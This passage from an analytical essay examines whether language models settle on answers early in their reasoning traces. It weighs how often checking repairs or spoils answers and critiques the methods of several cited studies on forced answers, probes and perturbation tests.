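By definition, the forced answer doesn't change after the settling point, whatever the later text does. Only the position of that point is informative, and even an early position can arise by chance. Suppose a model's forced answer has a 10% chance of changing at each of 20 evenly spaced steps, right up to the end of the trace. The model never settles on an answer, yet on average 40% of its trace comes after the last change, counting traces with no change as 100%.

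Answers in real traces seem to settle more than they do in the invented model. Datta and colleagues report that answer changes typically come early in the trace. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's confidence on MATH-500 is mostly near either its starting level or its final level. A study can test for settling more directly by reporting, at each cut, the share of traces whose answer changes at the next cut. In the invented model, that share stays at 10% to the end. If it falls close to zero halfway through real traces, their answers have settled by then.

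### When rare changes are worth the tokens

Checking can leave almost every answer as it was and still pay. Take an invented set of 100 traces, 92 of which have a right first answer. After writing that answer, the model checks it. Checking repairs three wrong answers and spoils one right one:

| First answer | Right after checking | Wrong after checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91 | 1 | 92 |
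| Wrong | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Checking leaves the answer unchanged in 96 of the 100 traces but raises accuracy from 92% to 94%, which removes a quarter of the errors. If each check takes 500 tokens, the 100 checks use 50,000 tokens to produce two extra right answers. At $50 per million output tokens, each extra right answer costs $1.25, which is easier to justify for a tax calculation than for a trivia quiz.

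The gain depends on three rates. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong first answers that checking repairs, and *s* the share of right first answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

In the example, the repair rate is 3 out of 8 (37.5%) and the spoiling rate is 1 out of 92 (about 1.1%). When 92% of first answers are right, checking raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than 11.5 times the spoiling rate. When half are right, the repair rate only has to exceed the spoiling rate. The same checking habits can therefore help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. With a repair rate of 20% and a spoiling rate of 5%, checking raises accuracy by 7.5 points if half the first answers are right and lowers it by 3 points if 92% are.

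Counting only the failures is misleading because it includes the right answers that the model abandoned and omits the wrong ones that it repaired, so it can't show whether the later reasoning did harm overall. In the example, one of the six wrong final answers, or 17%, replaced a right one. The Meta researchers counted this way when they reported that up to 52% of compressed models' failures had the right answer somewhere in the middle.

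### Measured repairs and spoilings

Chang and colleagues measured how often the first answer in a reasoning trace matches the final one. They used Gemini 3 Flash to find the sentence where the first answer appears in traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They report that the two answers matched in 95.78% of cases on MATH500, and that this held regardless of difficulty.

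The answer changed in about 4% of cases, as in the invented example. Chang and colleagues don't separate changes that corrected a wrong answer from those that spoiled a correct one or replaced one wrong answer with another. The later text's net effect on accuracy could therefore be anywhere from a gain of 4.2 points, if every change was a correction, to a loss of 4.2 points, if every change spoiled a correct answer.

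A change rate that doesn't vary with difficulty limits how well the model can be checking its answers to the hardest problems. Suppose 5% of first answers are wrong at an easy level and 40% at a hard one. If about 4% of answers change at both levels, the model might repair most of its wrong answers at the easy level, but at most about a tenth of them at the hard one. This supports Chang and colleagues' view that the model rarely revises an answer even when it is wrong. It suggests that this small model checks badly, but doesn't show that checking is useless.

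Traces without a final answer can't be included in such a comparison. In the same paper, 525 of this model's 8,000 MATH500 traces reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before the model finished its thinking, as did 351 of the 480 on AIME24. In some of these, the model may have kept changing its answer, so the 95.78% may overstate how often it keeps its first one.

Chang and colleagues object to rechecking an answer the model has already reached, but not to checking intermediate steps before there is a complete answer. When they trained models with a penalty on the tokens after the final answer first appears, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 52.8% less and its accuracy improved by 16.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 56.7% less and its accuracy improved by 11.5%. The penalty may not be what improved accuracy, because the training also rewarded right answers, and shorter traces are less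 likely to hit the token limit.

#### Right answers that the model loses

In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the loss of a right answer "answer drift". They search each trace for stated answers, such as a boxed result or "the answer is X", and say that the trace drifted if an earlier answer was right but the last one is wrong. They also track the share of traces with a wrong intermediate answer that still end with a right one.

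The training method splits each trace at the stated answers, rewarding the stretches that arrive at the right answer and penalising those that arrive at a wrong one. Reaching the right answer for the first time earns full credit, and repeating it earns less each time, down to a minimum. Compared with a standard training method, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1% to 59.5%. Responses were almost exactly as long, so the comparison tests whether better checking helps when the amount of text stays the same. The number of times per trace that the model gave up on an approach fell from 1.80 to 1.07. The improvement in accuracy was small and uneven, with a fall of 2.8 points on AIME 2025.

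Lee and colleagues also tried a simple bonus for short correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5% with the bonus and 61.8% without it, and they attribute the loss on AIME to weaker self-correction. But accuracy on AIME 2025 was slightly higher with the bonus, and the average over all four sets was almost the same (56.9% against 57.0%). Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that pressure to be brief removes useful checks.

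In both base-model traces that Lee and colleagues print as examples of drift, the last answer the model states is correct. The model reaches 279 on one problem and 237 on the other, checks the result several times and runs out of tokens before giving a final answer. These traces fit the definition of drift only if a missing final answer counts as a wrong one. A model that abandons a correct answer needs better checking, but in these two cases forcing an answer at the token limit would probably have been enough.

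#### The loss from continuing

The largest measurement of harm comes from Guan and colleagues, who found an average loss in accuracy of 9.03 percentage points between the best cut in a trace and its end. This doesn't measure the net effect of the later text, because they compare the end with the cut where accuracy was highest. The loss can therefore never be negative, and if later reasoning helped, the best cut would be near the end and there would be no loss. Picking the highest of many noisy values also inflates the figure.

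The loss is 1.8 points on MATH500, 4.9 on AIME, 12.4 on LiveCodeBench and 17.0 on GPQA-Diamond. The models' full-trace accuracy is similar on the last three, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the order. Part of the 17-point loss on GPQA-Diamond probably comes from lucky guesses at the right letter, which are much rarer on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The later reasoning may also lower accuracy on questions where each option can be made to sound plausible.

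Guan and colleagues also compared each cut with the one before it, which can show gains as well as losses. Early in the trace, accuracy rises more often than it falls. Later, most steps leave it unchanged, and in some stretches falls outnumber rises. This comes closest to a running count of answers corrected and answers spoiled, but it ignores the size of each change, so one large rise could outweigh several small falls. The data for the later stretches also come only from the longest traces.

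Later tokens can also produce a net gain, as they did when Lorup continued the traces that had been cut off at 32K tokens. Most of the settled traces in other studies are far shorter, so the same may not hold for them.

### Corrupting the text on each side of the boundary

If the answer doesn't depend on the later text, damaging that text shouldn't change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on gpt-oss-20b's traces from AIME 2025. They altered a fixed percentage of the numbers in part of each trace, raising or lowering each chosen number by 1 to 5. Then they forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer matched the one from the undamaged trace.

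They ran the test in two ways. To damage the earlier reasoning, they kept only the text up to the commitment boundary and altered numbers in it. To damage the later reasoning, they kept the whole trace and altered only the numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Text before the boundary | Text after the boundary | 20% of numbers altered | 50% of numbers altered |
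|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Removed | 100% | 100% |
| Altered | Removed | 61% | 27% |
| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |
| Altered | Intact | not tested | not tested |

(No numbers are altered in the first row, so both of its figures come from the same baseline.)

The answer is much more sensitive to damage before the boundary than after it. With 20% of the numbers altered, the difference is 34 points, too large to be due to chance even though AIME 2025 has few problems. Scalena and colleagues take this as evidence that the later steps are "epiphenomenal", a philosophical term for a by-product with no effects of its own.

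But the results for damaged later text don't fit that description. Altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, which could not happen if the text had no effect. Together with the first row, this suggests that the model reads the later text when it is there but can usually give the same answer without it. Corrupting text can change the answer even when removing it doesn't, because the model may use text that it doesn't need.

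Even the 28% doesn't prove that the later reasoning is useful. Many traces restate the answer near the end, and if that restatement is altered, the model may copy the altered number, as Garcia's models did. Copying probably doesn't explain everything, though. If the final sentence states the answer as one number, altering half of the numbers should change that statement about half of the time, but fewer than half of the answers changed.

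The two conditions also keep different amounts of clean text. Suppose a trace contains 400 numbers and the boundary falls in the middle. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary leaves 160 clean ones, because the second half of the trace has been removed. Altering 20% of the numbers after it leaves 360, including all those before the boundary. The text up to the boundary was enough to reproduce the answer in every trace that the researchers kept. Only the second condition therefore includes clean text sufficient for the answer, so some of the difference in survival follows from the design.

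The untested combination matters most for judging whether checking works. Suppose the model solves a problem by one method before the boundary and by another after it. Removing the second solution changes nothing, because the first is enough. Damaging the first might also change nothing if the second is still there. Tests that damage one solution at a time would then show no effect, even though the answer survives each test only because the other solution remains.

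Running that combination with the original later text could let the model copy the original answer from it. Letting the model write a new continuation from the damaged text would be better. When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 39% of the forced answers changed. If the model could recover the original answer in a third of those cases by continuing from the damaged text, the later reasoning would be doing what checking is supposed to do.

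The results come from one model and one competition, and only from traces that passed the researchers' filters. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later tokens are useless. Their method measures the effect on a forced answer, and they say the text might do other things, such as calibrate the model's confidence, support follow-up questions or change its behaviour when it samples its reply. They add that the later text may have had a role during training that no test of a finished trace can reveal.

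### An available answer and a decision

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, by Datta and colleagues, argues that models commit to an answer early. As evidence, it reports that many forced answers either never changed or stopped changing early, and that a probe could recognise a settled answer on several kinds of task.

A forced answer shows only which answer is available at that point in the trace, not whether the model has settled on it. A student who has to circle an option before doing any working will circle something, and reaching the same option later doesn't mean the student had decided at the start. On an easy question, recall and calculation will often give the same answer, so a match between the forced answer and the final one doesn't show which process produced the final reply.

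For the argument to work, "decided" has to mean that the model would have ended on the same answer even if it had written a different continuation. One trace can't show this. Suppose the forced answer at some cut is B, and 80% of the continuations the model might write from there would end on B. A recorded trace is one of those continuations, so 80% of the time it will end on B and the model will seem to have already decided at that cut, even though the answer was still open.

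Models can abandon answers they seemed confident in. Scalena and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b moved towards an answer other than its final one on MATH-500, it gave that answer an average probability of 0.69 before dropping it. Two traces of the same question also tended to visit the same rival answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 between their sets of rivals (1 would mean identical sets). This suggests that the detours come from the problem and are not just random noise in the readouts.

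*Reasoning Theater* includes two DeepSeek-R1 traces that show how similar a settled answer and an open one can look. One question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The activation probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start and stayed the same while the model went through all four options three times. The other question asks what a line of Python code prints. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the trace identified the code as Python 3, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed. Stopping at 90% confidence would have saved tokens on both questions but given the wrong answer to the second.

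#### Does the text of doubt go with real doubt?

If the later text were only explanation, phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" should be about as common when the model is confident as when it isn't. The researchers behind *Reasoning Theater* tested this on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions in MMLU-Redux. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the steps where the model reconsidered, suddenly realised something or backtracked. Then they separated the 215 traces in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout from the other 307, and counted the labelled steps as a fraction of all steps:

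| Type of step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 |

These steps are about twice as common in the less confident traces, at four to five per 100 steps compared with two in the confident traces. The paper concludes that such steps reflect real uncertainty when they appear, but the table supports a weaker version of this claim. The abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the confident traces contain them at nearly half the rate of the others. The figures for backtracking alone are so small that rounding makes their ratio unreliable.

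Harder questions could also produce both lower confidence and more reconsidering, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore looked for a link within individual traces. They defined a belief shift as a 20% move in the leading answer's probability between two consecutive steps, and looked for labelled steps within ten steps of it. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which suggests that the text followed the change. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the labelled steps tended to come before the shifts, and changing the window or the threshold altered the results a good deal. These results don't show whether the written doubt causes the change of answer, describes it or merely tends to appear in the same traces.

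Another limitation of the grouping is that a trace counts as confident only if the probe favoured its *final* answer from the start, and that answer is known only once the trace has ended. A trace that began with 90% confidence in an answer it later dropped goes into the other group. To judge early commitment, one would need to count how many of the traces that began with 90% confidence in any answer ended on a different one.

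Scalena and colleagues also found plenty of hedging after the commitment boundary, so the words alone are a poor guide to whether the answer could still change. The evidence supports early commitment for many recall questions, where the model has a confident answer from the first step and keeps it to the end. It doesn't support early commitment in every trace whose answer stayed the same.

### Tokens before the answer

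An answer that first appears late in the trace doesn't necessarily mean the model needed most of the trace, because the model may have spent much of that text on an approach that failed.

Lee and colleagues found a good deal of repeated work in 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on AIME 2024. They counted numbers that kept recurring in calculations. Among the shortest fifth of the traces, those that ended wrong had 14.6 such repetitions per 100 words, compared with 4.9 for those that ended right. This repetition can come before any final answer, so even early tokens may be unnecessary. The count comes from a simple pattern search, so it may include numbers the model had good reason to reuse.

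In the perturbation test, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and 61% of the answers stayed the same. Either the model didn't need many of those numbers or it could recover from the errors, and the test doesn't show which. Lorup's training also slightly shortened the thinking before the settling point with little loss of accuracy, so at least some of that text was unnecessary.

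A failed approach can still be useful if it rules something out, and a passage that restates the question may help the model keep track of a long problem. To find out whether a passage mattered, someone would have to remove it, let the model continue from the shortened trace many times, and compare the results with those from continuations that kept the passage.

### What would show that the later tokens do nothing

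A convincing test would choose the cut without using the rest of the trace, for example at the third agreeing readout. The model would then write perhaps 20 new continuations from the cut, each to its natural end. The researchers would force an answer at the cut and at the end of each continuation, so that any awkwardness in the forced ending affects both. Comparing these answers with the reference solution would show which continuations corrected a wrong answer and which made a right answer wrong. If the continuations disagreed with one another, the answer was not yet settled at the cut.

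The researchers could then delete or corrupt parts of the same prefixes. Besides the conditions in the perturbation test, they would need a damaged prefix with a fresh continuation, and a full trace with every restatement of the answer removed. Replacing the later text with unrelated text of the same length would help separate the effects of content and length. Testing several kinds of task would be more useful than a larger sample from one competition, since a check that adds nothing on a recall question might catch an error in a long calculation.

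Later text can be useful without changing any answers, because it can make the model's confidence more accurate. In the invented set of 100 traces, checking left 91 right answers and 5 wrong ones unchanged. Suppose the model gave all 96 a probability of 80% before checking, and afterwards gave the right ones 95% and the wrong ones 60%. Someone could then send the less confident answers to a person for review. To measure this effect, the researchers should record the probability of the complete answer at the cut and at the end, separately for right and wrong answers.

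They should also compare the written replies. Forcing the model to fill in an answer box leaves out the explanation, which is often what the user wants. The model could write one full reply from the cut trace and another from the whole trace, and graders who don't know which is which could check the working for errors. For conversations, the comparison should include a follow-up question that depends on the reasoning.

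No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers have to say in advance how small an effect they would ignore. If checking changes whether the answer is right in 4% of traces, fixing as many answers as it spoils, one trace for each of MATH500's 500 problems gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 points either side of zero. That is nearly wide enough to include the two-point gain in the invented example. Ruling out a net effect of more than half a point in either direction would take about 6,000 traces.
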